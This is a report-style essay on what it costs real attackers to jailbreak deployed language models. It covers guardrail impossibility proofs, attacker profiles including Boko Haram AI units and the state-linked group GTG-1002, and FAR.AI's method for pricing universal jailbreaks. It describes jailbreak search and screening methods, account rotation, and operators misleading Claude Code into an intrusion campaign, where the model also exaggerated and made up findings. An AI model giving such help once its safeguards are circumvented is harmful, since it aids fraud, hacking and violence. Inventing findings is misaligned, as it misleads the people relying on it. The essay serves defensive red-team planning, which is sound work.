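# What it costs realistic attackers to jailbreak deployed language models, and how red-team budgets should follow

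## What does it mean to put a price on breaking a model's safeguards?

Jailbreaking is getting an AI model to give help that its developer has tried to stop it from giving. The models in this report are large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of human writing and then produce text or computer code in response to written requests. Deploying a model means letting outsiders use it, normally through a chat service or through a programming interface that accepts requests from customers' own software and charges for them. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users see only its output. The exception is open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and the developer cannot monitor that copy or ban its users.

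Language models learn from text that includes harmful writing, and some of what they can do would help a fraudster, a hacker or somebody building a weapon. *Safeguards* are the barriers developers put in the way. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add separate filters that can block what the user sends or what the model writes back. They also monitor traffic for signs of abuse and close accounts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) groups such barriers by whether they sit in the training data, the model, the application around it, or the underlying cloud and network infrastructure.

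A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have refused. Many jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking, so whoever finds one pays for the search only once. Studies differ on how many requests count as "most". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than 75 per cent, and by that standard the cost of breaking leading models varied by over a hundredfold.

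Developers learn about these weaknesses from red teams, people or programs that attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. A red team, like any real attacker, works under a query budget, the number of queries it may send to the model. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which some authors define as the share of attempts that work and others as the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt works. If an attack succeeds on one try in fifty, its success rate is 2 per cent under the first definition but above 99 per cent under the second, provided the attacker may try each request 300 times and the tries are independent.

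### Why the price matters more than the possibility

In May 2026 *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every prompt an adversary might write. NIST publicised the proof in June. Vassilev adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which states that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

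Vassilev's argument treats all the guardrails together as one checker, which accepts a statement about a prompt only when it can verify a proof of that statement. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anybody can make a forbidden prompt longer. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, so the statement "no program of length *n* or less prints this prompt" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify that statement for even one of them, a small program could search through all prompts and all proofs, find such a case and print the prompt. The program needs only about log *n* bits to store the number *n*, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n*. It would then have printed a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. There are therefore some truths about forbidden prompts that the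 checker cannot verify, and Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy.

That last step is weaker than the theorem. The unprovable truths in the proof concern the length of the shortest program that could print a given prompt, and a filter can recognise a prompt as forbidden without knowing that length. A filter that blocks everything is also perfectly secure, though useless. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) treat this point more carefully in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* by requiring a guard to block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. They prove that if the model can produce any finite string, such a guard exists only when an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but in general not for a policy about what code will do when run. In practice outputs have a maximum length, so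 an exact guard exists in principle, though possibly nobody knows how to build it. Vassilev also claims a version of his theorem for prompts of limited length, but the persuasive part of his argument there is the practical point that there are too many possible prompts for any organisation to test them all.

Past attacks give us a better reason than logic does to expect that someone will break a model's safeguards. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve recent defences. Most had seemed nearly unbreakable in their designers' own tests, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

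A developer cannot tell from the proofs or the broken defences how worried to be. Amer and colleagues say their result does not determine how likely a successful attack is or what it would cost. They add that a low average error rate is not reassuring either, because an adversary chooses the inputs and has no reason to choose average ones. They advise replacing "the system must never output X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

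Vassilev reaches a similar conclusion. He wants red teams to search constantly for new jailbreaks, developers to update the guardrails against what they find, and organisations to plan how to limit the damage from successful attacks. The aim, he told NIST, is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He doubts that reaching it will be cheap. Finding an unknown flaw in ordinary software has often taken the resources of a state, he says, but language models take instructions in human language, which offers practically endless ways to hide an intention.

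### Where the idea of a "cost to break" comes from

Cryptographers have long rated a cipher by its work factor, the computing effort needed to break it, and called it secure when that effort is out of an adversary's reach. No such calculation was available for ordinary software, and the idea reached it through economics. Anderson writes in *Security Economics* that people sometimes date the field to a talk he gave in December 2001, though he thinks the story is more complicated. After working with the economist Hal Varian at Berkeley, he helped organise the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security in June 2002.

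Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* argues that insecurity comes at least as much from incentives as from bad engineering. His opening example is cash-machine fraud. American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks grew careless and suffered far more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

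The same paper works through an example in which a large program contains a million bugs, each of which a tester would meet once in a billion hours on average. An attacker with a day job can test for 1,000 hours a year, and a government defender has 10 million hours. After a year the attacker has found one bug. The defender has tested for ten thousand times as long and has still probably missed that bug. Anderson gives the defender 100,000 bugs and a 10 per cent chance of having found the attacker's, but his own inputs yield 10,000 bugs and 1 per cent, which strengthens his point. The result depends on different testers finding different bugs, and how far they do so varies. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, report later work on the FreeBSD operating system in which separate people were likely to rediscover the same vulnerabilities, so a defender's search did remove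 some of the bugs an attacker could have found.

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defined the *cost to break* a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He suggested that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. In a footnote, he added that this holds only if the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An attacker can spread the cost of a universal jailbreak in this way.

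Schechter also proposed measuring the price by offering a public reward for vulnerabilities. If somebody sells the developer one, the cost to break was no higher than the reward. If the developer repairs everything that people report and the reports stop, the cost is at least the reward. The second inference assumes that everyone able to find a flaw for less would rather sell it than use it, which is doubtful for an intelligence service. Such markets did appear, and Anderson and Moore describe two firms that bought vulnerabilities but did not publish what they paid. They also mention an older approach, in which banking standards for card terminals set a minimum cost for various kinds of compromise.

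For language models, the corresponding quantity is the *cost to jailbreak*, which is the expected amount a stated attacker spends, using a stated method, before obtaining a working jailbreak. Schechter's definition instead uses the cheapest route open to anybody, which no study can observe. Researchers can observe what one method costs them, but someone with a better idea may pay less. When a search finds no jailbreak, they report a lower bound on the cost, which applies only to the kind of search they ran.

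### What attackers spend, and when they go ahead

Jailbreaking a model takes money, time, accounts and expertise. Money pays for requests to the model, computing power and any tools or other models the attacker uses. Time includes all the hours people work on the attack, paid or unpaid. Accounts matter when the developer bans users, because a banned attacker needs a new identity before sending another request. Expertise includes both skill at getting past safeguards and knowledge of the subject, because a person who knows no chemistry cannot tell whether the answer they extracted is correct.

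Attackers can substitute one resource for another up to a point. They can use money to hire experts, or make up for a lack of skill with patience. But how well this works varies between attackers, and some cannot do it at all. A lone extremist with savings, for example, may have no way to hire a chemist. Estimates therefore need an attacker profile that specifies the money, time, skill, accounts and motive assumed for a class of attackers.

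Given a profile, the simplest decision rule is that an attacker proceeds if

*p* × *V* − *C* > *A*

where *p* is the chance that the attempt yields a working jailbreak, *V* is what the jailbreak is worth to the attacker, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and *A* is the net gain from the next best option. The attacker must also be able to afford *C*, and this is the condition that Vassilev's goal addresses. A safeguard can deter a rich attacker whom it could never exhaust, simply by making the attempt a bad bargain.

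*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) develops a fuller version for thieves who break into computer systems. The thief weighs the likely loot against the likely punishment, reuses one exploit on successive victims until defenders discover and patch it, and gives up if the total return would not cover the cost of finding the exploit. Schechter and Smith restricted the model to thieves because thieves avoid attacks they expect to lose money on, which they noted cannot be assumed of terrorists. For such adversaries, *V* has to represent the value of whatever they care about, and it may be very large.

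The term *A* is the easiest to forget. If one model refuses, an attacker may turn to a rival developer's model with weaker safeguards, an open-weight model, a search engine or a criminal supplier. *Uplift* is how much a model improves an attacker's chance of causing harm over what they could do without it. Where uplift is small, even a cheap jailbreak changes little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, accounts for this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that aid cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores capability gain, breadth, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three. Capability gain counts for most, and a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero on it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises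 against relying on the scale before then.

Most published tests leave *C* out. They fix a query budget and report a success rate, which Ehghaghi and colleagues say answers "how often, but not at what cost". A model jailbroken on the first try and one jailbroken on the tenth both show a 100 per cent success rate under a budget of ten queries. In their own measurements, one automated attack succeeded on 99 per cent of test requests against the smallest version of an open-weight model and on 97 per cent against a version fourteen times larger, within ten queries each. But reaching a 50 per cent success rate took 15.5 trillion arithmetic operations on the small version and 38.9 trillion on the large one. Computation is only part of an attacker's costs, and researchers who run downloaded models on their own machines don't risk losing accounts.

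The prices can be far apart. In an invented case, testers make 100 attempts at each of two models, North and South, and have a 50 per cent chance of ending up with a working jailbreak on each.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Requests (100 at 2 cents) | $2 | $2 |
| Replacement accounts | none | $200 (20 at $10) |
| Skilled labour | none | $1,500 (25 hours at $60) |
| Cost of 100 attempts | $2 | $1,702 |
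| Average cost to jailbreak (two rounds) | $4 | $3,404 |

A round of attempts is worth $250 before costs to a fraudster who values a jailbreak at $500 and has no better option. After costs, he can expect to gain $248 on North and lose $1,452 on South. Suppose North's developer improves its safeguards until a round succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. By that measure the model is ten times safer, but a jailbreak still costs about $40, so the fraudster still comes out ahead. South's success rate is still 50 per cent, yet it remains far too expensive for him. An enthusiast with the same skill, who would spend the 25 hours for nothing, pays only $202 for the same $250 chance.

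## Who attacks deployed models, and what can they spend?

The fraudster and the enthusiast in that invented case differed only in whether they counted their own hours as a cost. Real attackers differ far more. Security researchers have listed the staff, time and money they assume each class of attacker has, while developers, academics and reporters have described particular attackers who were caught or interviewed. None of the cases below includes a full account of what the attacker spent on getting past a model's safeguards, so most of the figures are upper limits on what attackers could spend.

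### The means that RAND assumes

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. They interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from leading AI companies, and sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each category describes an operation rather than the people behind it, so a half-hearted attempt by a capable group counts as OC2. The table below condenses the definitions, which were reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Its last column converts them into working hours, assuming that "several" means three to six and that a working week is forty hours.

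| Category | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Many hobbyist hackers | 24–48 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Many professional hackers working alone | 120–240 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, insiders | 4,800–9,600 |
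| OC4 | 100 people from a range of professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | About 200,000 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 4 million or more |

It is safer to treat money and labour as separate limits. OC4 has ten times OC3's budget but more than twenty times its hours, and paying wages of $50 an hour from its $10 million would leave nothing for equipment. Nevo and colleagues describe the categories as thresholds along a continuum. Their experts agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5.

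The RAND scale describes attackers who try to steal a model's weights, also called its parameters, and Nevo and colleagues set aside the misuse of ordinary paid access. A thief starts outside the company with no way in, whereas a jailbreaker starts as a customer whose requests the developer's system accepts and records. RAND's attackers know about software flaws, recruiting informants and, at the top of the scale, physical operations. Little of that helps somebody who has to get an answer out of a chatbot and judge whether it is right. A thief who copies the weights also has them for good, but developers can usually close a jailbreak once they learn of it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, and the attacker then has to pay again.

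RAND's limits on money and time apply to jailbreaking better than its descriptions of skill do. Its definitions don't specify how many accounts an attacker has or how much the attacker wants to succeed.

Recent tests by FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the leaderboard that Timm and colleagues described, give an idea of what these budgets buy. Its testers found universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each in request fees, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. An OC1 attacker could pay those fees three times over, though they exclude the labour of the people who designed the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same set of roughly 1,500 attacks. According to the same notes, a determined expert needs weeks to break those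 two developers' models, which puts them out of reach of OC1 but within reach of OC2.

### The attackers that developers name

Developers also describe attackers in their safety frameworks, where they promise extra protection once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability and define that level partly by whom the model would help. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives meaningful help to a "novice", anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known threat. The higher "Critical" threshold concerns experts who could use a model to develop a dangerous new threat. The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 drew a similar line at people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one at state weapons programmes of moderate means. Google DeepMind's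 February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to a "low-resourced actor" whom a model might help to cause mass casualties.

None of these definitions includes a sum of money or a number of hours. Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to needing one, because it required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get consistent dangerous help. A red team cannot plan from the word "realistic", which could mean one person working for a weekend or a syndicate working for six months. The policy was more specific about theft. It listed criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies among those that security at that level had to keep out, and it left out states that target the company in particular.

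The frameworks also omit some attackers. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) argues that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and models that act on their own, and underrepresent terrorists' use of AI. The criticism has some merit, because OpenAI's novice is a person who wants a biological or chemical weapon, while the only terrorist organisation whose use of AI anyone has studied closely has mostly wanted better conventional explosives and tactics. A developer may reasonably reserve its strongest safeguards for the worst outcomes, but an attacker planning conventional violence then faces weaker safeguards and needs to spend less.

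### Hobbyists and lone attackers

RAND puts many hobbyist hackers in OC1. The OC1 budget looks about right for somebody jailbreaking models for fun, but its several days of work is probably too short, because a hobbyist who enjoys the work can keep at it every evening for a year. A hobbyist can also afford the cash price of jailbreaking a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Hobbyists matter less for the harm they intend than for the jailbreaks they publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to disclose jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that both require an indefinite confidentiality agreement, and that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak that worked for chemical weapons, and got an automated reply. Until the developer fixes a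 published jailbreak, the next user only has to find the post. FAR.AI compiled its test largely from public jailbreaks, so the figure of under $300 excludes much of the unpaid work that went into finding them.

A lone attacker who intends violence would use the same free supply. The RAND report has no category for such a person, and OC1 is the closest match. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that lack of ability has historically held back extremists' mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motive has. If so, lone attackers have the most to gain from a model, and they are also the least able to pay for expertise or notice wrong answers.

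Hardly anyone has documented what attackers do. The Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* describes a user of a pro-ISIS chatroom who claimed that an AI program had answered a question about explosives, and that the paid version would go further. The project's researchers tried the same program and could not confirm the claim. The user may have been boasting or may have used a method the researchers didn't have.

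Some lone attackers may not need a jailbreak at all. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that, in tests by the group Tech Against Terrorism, models refused only 57 per cent of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. Some of the other 43 per cent may have been questions that a model ought to answer, since planning an attack also involves maps and timetables. But the cost to jailbreak was zero for any harmful question among them.

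### Criminal groups

RAND puts lone professional criminals in OC2 and well-known gangs in OC3. Evidence on what they pay comes mainly from services that sell criminals a model that won't refuse. In July 2023 the security firm Netenrich reported that one of these, FraudGPT, cost $200 a month or $1,700 a year. *Malla*, a 2024 study by Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University, examined 212 such services. One charged 78 cents for fifty messages and another about $65 a month. The study estimated that one seller took in about $28,000 over two months.

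These prices limit what a buyer would spend on a jailbreak, since nobody who can rent a compliant model for $65 a month has reason to spend $1,500 of labour on breaking one of similar quality. Revenue limits what a seller can spend on jailbreaks, and $28,000 would pay for two OC2 operations but is less than 3 per cent of an OC3 budget. These figures come from the market's early days, when the models behind it were much weaker than today's. Some sellers offered access to jailbroken commercial models, while others ran downloaded open-weight models that had no safeguards to break, so the revenue is evidence of demand for compliant models but weak evidence of how hard anyone worked to get past a good safeguard.

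In later cases, the attackers seem to have had modest skill. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone who appeared to have little ability to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, had used Claude to build it and was selling it for $400 to $1,200 a package. GNET describes hackers who easily got past the guardrails of leading models and used the models to find weaknesses, evade defences and build tools. Researchers who examined the attack said the hackers had no state backing and were less skilled than other groups. GNET also reports that criminals with modest resources gain the most from AI. It cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which counted 89 per cent more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024. That figure covers every use of AI, including the many that no safeguard is meant to stop, so it doesn't measure jailbreaking.

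Some criminals do jailbreak models, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention in passing that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks for hacking, without saying how much effort it took. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Google has disrupted an attacker who had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw the software's maker didn't yet know about, but it is unclear whether the attacker had to break a safeguard. Criminals who want money should give up when Schechter and Smith's thieves do, once the attack is no longer profitable. Sharing can delay that point, and GNET finds that criminals frequently exchange jailbreaking methods and tools online, so hundreds may benefit from one person's search.

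### Terrorist organisations

The fullest account of any attacker comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist movement Boko Haram and published her findings in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members told her that both main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to get help with weapons and explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards.

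The factions had organised this. Foreign operatives came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders. One session included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from the Islamic State West Africa Province, the faction aligned with Islamic State. The trainers taught both ordinary chatbot use and jailbreaking, and trainees could ask them for help when a model refused a request. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the trainers also supplied laptops with encryption software and a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from.

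Each faction then set up its own AI unit of five to twenty people, according to ASIS. The units managed paid subscriptions to several services and passed answers to commanders, while ordinary fighters mostly had no access. If a developer blocked an account, they moved to another. Daniel Byman of Georgetown University, quoted in The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle*, says terrorist groups have been "mixing and matching" AI systems to avoid the companies' guardrails. For such a group, the relevant cost is that of jailbreaking the least protected model that can answer the question.

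RAND's OC3 covers well-resourced terrorist organisations and assumes ten experienced security professionals, several months and $1 million. The Nigerian units had about that many people and far more time, but on this evidence they had fighters who had taken a course and could call the teacher, rather than ten security professionals. They probably also spent little. If twenty people each had a $20 monthly plan on six services, the subscriptions would have cost $2,400 a month, or about $29,000 a year, plus the laptops. These numbers are illustrative and the real spending is unknown, but it is hard to see how it could have approached $1 million. The foreign trainers' time may well have been the largest cost, and their network could spread it across several groups. Juelich thinks ISIS has probably given similar training to its other affiliates.

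Such a group will also sacrifice lives, which a budget in dollars doesn't measure. One Islamic State West Africa Province unit used AI to work out how to jump motorcycles over the defensive trenches around army bases. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Doubling the price of a subscription would not have deterred those commanders.

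The interviews are good evidence that the group had trained people, money and spare accounts, but much weaker evidence of how many hours or attempts a jailbreak took. The interviewees had left the movement and were recalling events from months or years earlier, and outsiders cannot check most of what they described. They also differed on how much the safeguards got in their way. According to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, one told Juelich that the group had received an answer to everything it asked. Others described refusals that trained users could get round. Many requests were about vehicle repair or logistics, which the models would not have refused anyway.

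The evidence is also ageing, since most of the AI use in the study dates from 2024. The AI companies told the *New York Times* that their safeguards have improved a great deal since then, and Juelich did not test whether the same methods would still work. ASIS calls the companies' claim debatable and points to the Tech Against Terrorism result above, but that test measured how often models answer plain questions, not how well they resist a trained group that keeps trying. Judging by FAR.AI's model-by-model results, both sides could be right, since some developers have added weeks to the expert labour a jailbreak takes and others have not.

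Researchers disagree less about how much AI helped the group. Juelich did not measure this and does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would not otherwise have happened. Graig Klein of Leiden University told Modern Ghana that AI multiplies the force these groups already have and is unlikely to lead to new kinds of attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, likewise predicts that the effect will be cumulative and that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial and freely available tools. Some former members did say that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. A faction that used its AI unit to pursue them would attack the models' strongest safeguards with the same patience and spare accounts, and would have more reason to pay for outside experts.

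### States

A state could outspend every attacker described so far. RAND reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. It also reports that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year, and that the most capable states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

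Nevo and colleagues warn against pricing attacks by state agencies one at a time. An agency has often already paid for a capability and will use it again, so one more attack costs it far less than the $500,000 that a way of breaking into the Chrome browser might cost to buy or develop. Similarly, an agency that keeps a few jailbreaking specialists on its payroll pays almost nothing extra to have them attack a new model, and the few hundred dollars in fees would be negligible.

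The clearest case of a state using a commercial model is one that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It had noticed suspicious activity two months earlier and traced it to a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The operators misled the model about what it was doing because it would otherwise probably have refused. They also had to check its work, because it exaggerated some findings and made up others.

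In RAND's terms the sponsor belongs in OC4 or above, but little about the operation looks expensive. The group relied mainly on hacking tools that anyone can download and a model that anyone can pay to use. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts the group used, what it paid or how long it took to get past the safeguards. Only Anthropic could see the traffic, and some security researchers complained that it had released no technical details that others could use to check its account. If that account is accurate, GTG-1002 probably spent little on jailbreaking because it did not need to spend more. A rich attacker may spend far less than its budget on a weak safeguard, so that spending does not show how much it would pay to break a strong one.

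### The attackers nobody has caught

Every case so far involves somebody who got caught, boasted or left the organisation, but many attacks never come to light. In RAND's interviews, several national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intruders of that kind go undiscovered for years. Nevo and colleagues conclude that estimates based only on detected operations will systematically underrate how feasible and how common the advanced methods are.

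Suppose 100 clumsy attackers and 100 careful ones jailbreak a model in the same year, and the developer detects 80 of the clumsy ones and 5 of the careful ones. Its threat report then covers 85 attackers, 94 per cent of them clumsy, although the true share is half. Readers would conclude that most attackers are amateurs who reuse old tricks. They would also underestimate how long attackers are willing to keep trying, because a detected attacker's effort ends when the developer closes the account.

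Something like this happened with Boko Haram. Before Juelich's interviews, researchers had mostly inferred jihadists' use of AI from the propaganda they could see online, and the prevailing view was that adoption was slow and largely confined to propaganda. Juelich found units that had been using AI to work on weapons and tactics for a year or more. Interviews are also biased, since they reach only people who have left the group and are willing to talk, but their bias differs from that of a developer's logs.

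Developers' logs also don't cover people who run their own copies of open-weight models, and developers choose which of the cases they do see to publish. A disclosed case therefore shows that somebody with at least the means it describes has tried, but attackers with greater means may have gone undetected or unreported.

### Attacker profiles

The profiles below combine the resources attackers are assumed to have with how they have been observed to behave. "Sourced" means RAND, a researcher or a reporter gives the figure or description for that class of attacker. RAND's figures are assumptions, and they concern theft rather than jailbreaking. "Inferred" means the entry is a judgement from related evidence, including the conversion of RAND's staff and time into hours. Each money figure is an upper limit for one operation.

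| Profile | Money | Hours | Skill | Accounts | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious hobbyist | Up to $1,000 (sourced) | 24–48, or far more if the work is fun (inferred) | Limited security expertise (sourced) | Unknown | Long for some, since their time feels free (inferred) |
| Lone attacker who intends violence | Up to $1,000 (inferred) | Unknown | Low, and unable to judge technical answers (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
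| Criminal working alone | Up to $10,000 (sourced) | 120–240 (inferred) | Broad security skill, or a rented service in its place (sourced) | Replaceable through resellers (inferred) | Until it stops paying (inferred) |
| Criminal group | Up to $1 million (sourced) | 4,800–9,600 (inferred) | Ten experienced professionals (sourced) | Many (inferred) | Months, while it pays (inferred) |
| Terrorist organisation | Up to $1 million (sourced), probably far less in practice (inferred) | Unknown, though units have 5–20 people (sourced) | Fighters whom outside specialists have trained (sourced) | Several, across services, with replacements (sourced) | Years (sourced) |
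| State agency | $10 million, or $1 billion for a top priority (sourced) | 200,000, or 4 million and more (inferred) | 100 to 1,000 specialists (sourced) | Unknown | A year or more (sourced) |

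## How is the dollar cost of a jailbreak calculated?

To know whether any of these attackers could afford a jailbreak, we need a price. In July 2026, FAR.AI made the most detailed public attempt to calculate one, with its AI Security Leaderboard. The leaderboard's best-known prices are $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They come from the same experiment but were calculated differently, so comparing them directly exaggerates the gap.

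### How FAR.AI ran the search

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks and wrote software to combine them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so they tested a sample. Their software drew 1,000 candidates at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 from blocks that usually work in practice. They tested all 1,500 on four models: Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each.

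Running every candidate on all 360 requests against all four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the testers screened candidates in three stages. The first stage, which took 240,000 attempts, tested each candidate on eight requests per domain. A candidate went forward in a domain only if it worked on at least four. The second stage used 24 new requests, and candidates had to succeed on half of them. The remaining candidates ran on all 72 requests in the domain and had to work on at least 54 to meet the 75 per cent threshold for a universal jailbreak in that domain.

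An automated judge classified which answers counted as harmful help, and five of FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand to check it. The judge wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failures as jailbreaks and missed 23.6 per cent of successful jailbreaks. These misses lower the measured success rates, which raises the calculated costs. If the judge missed the same share of every candidate's successes, a candidate would have to succeed about 98 per cent of the time to have a measured success rate of 75 per cent.

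In biology the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks, and at that rate even a perfect candidate would score only 67 per cent on average. The misses cannot be spread that evenly, because the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's misses weaken the evidence from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the testers found no universal biology jailbreak. The testers more likely found none because both models' developers block most plain biology requests before the model writes anything.

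### The four terms of the formula

The formula describes an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and wants one universal jailbreak in one domain. He takes candidates in random order, screens each on a few requests, confirms the promising ones on many more, and stops at the first that passes. His expected cost is

*cost* = *price per attempt* × *attempts per candidate* × *candidates tried* × *duplication factor*

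Timm and colleagues calculate the price per attempt by multiplying the tokens each attempt used by the developer's price per token, then averaging over all the candidates. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The price per attempt leaves out the judge, the attacker's working hours and any replacement accounts. It can fall as safeguards improve. When Timm and colleagues sent Claude Fable 5 their harmful requests with no jailbreak, its filters rejected every one before the model wrote anything. If Anthropic doesn't charge for rejected requests, those failures cost the attacker almost nothing in fees.

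**Attempts per candidate.** An attacker cannot observe a candidate's true success rate, only how often it worked in a sample. Timm and colleagues want a sample large enough to tell a candidate that works 75 per cent of the time from one that works 85 per cent of the time. They allow a 5 per cent chance of accepting the weaker candidate and require an 80 per cent chance of accepting the stronger. The standard formula for the sample size is

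*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5 and 80 per cent, and 0.10 is the margin between the two success rates. The two products in the bracket are 0.712 and 0.301. Their sum divided by 0.10 is 10.13, whose square is 102.6, so the attacker needs 103 attempts. The margin matters a great deal, because a margin of five points would take 441 attempts and one of twenty points only 21.

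In their cost formula, Timm and colleagues count 78 successes out of 103 as a pass. A candidate with a true success rate of 75 per cent reaches that threshold nearly half the time, and reducing its chance to 5 per cent would require a threshold of about 85. They partly correct for this by discounting middling success rates before they apply the test, which cuts the candidate's chance of passing to a little over a third. In their sensitivity checks, changing the shape of the discount barely affected the prices.

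Most candidates have success rates far below 75 per cent, so running all 103 attempts on each would be wasteful. The screen uses the first eight attempts, and only candidates that succeed on at least four go on to the other 95. A candidate with a true success rate of 20 per cent passes about 5.6 per cent of the time, so it uses an average of 8 + 0.056 × 95, or about 13, attempts. The screen rarely rejects good candidates, and one with a true rate of 75 per cent passes 97 per cent of the time. Mediocre candidates waste far more attempts than weak ones. A candidate that works half the time passes the screen 64 per cent of the time and then almost always fails confirmation, so it uses about 68 attempts on average.

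Timm and colleagues estimate how many candidates an attacker tries before one passes both the screen and the confirmation. They add up each candidate's chance of passing both and divide the size of the pool by the total. If 20 candidates out of 1,000 are certain to pass and the rest are certain to fail, the attacker tries about 50 before finding one.

The **duplication factor** measures how much successful candidates repeat the same idea. Timm and colleagues compare the building blocks of each pair of candidates, ignoring any that every candidate has, and divide the number the pair share by the number that appear in either. Two candidates with three blocks each, two of them shared, have an overlap of two in four, or 0.5. If ten equally good candidates each overlap the other nine by 0.5, the duplication factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. If all ten are identical, the factor is 10, and the price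 is the same as if the pool held a single jailbreak.

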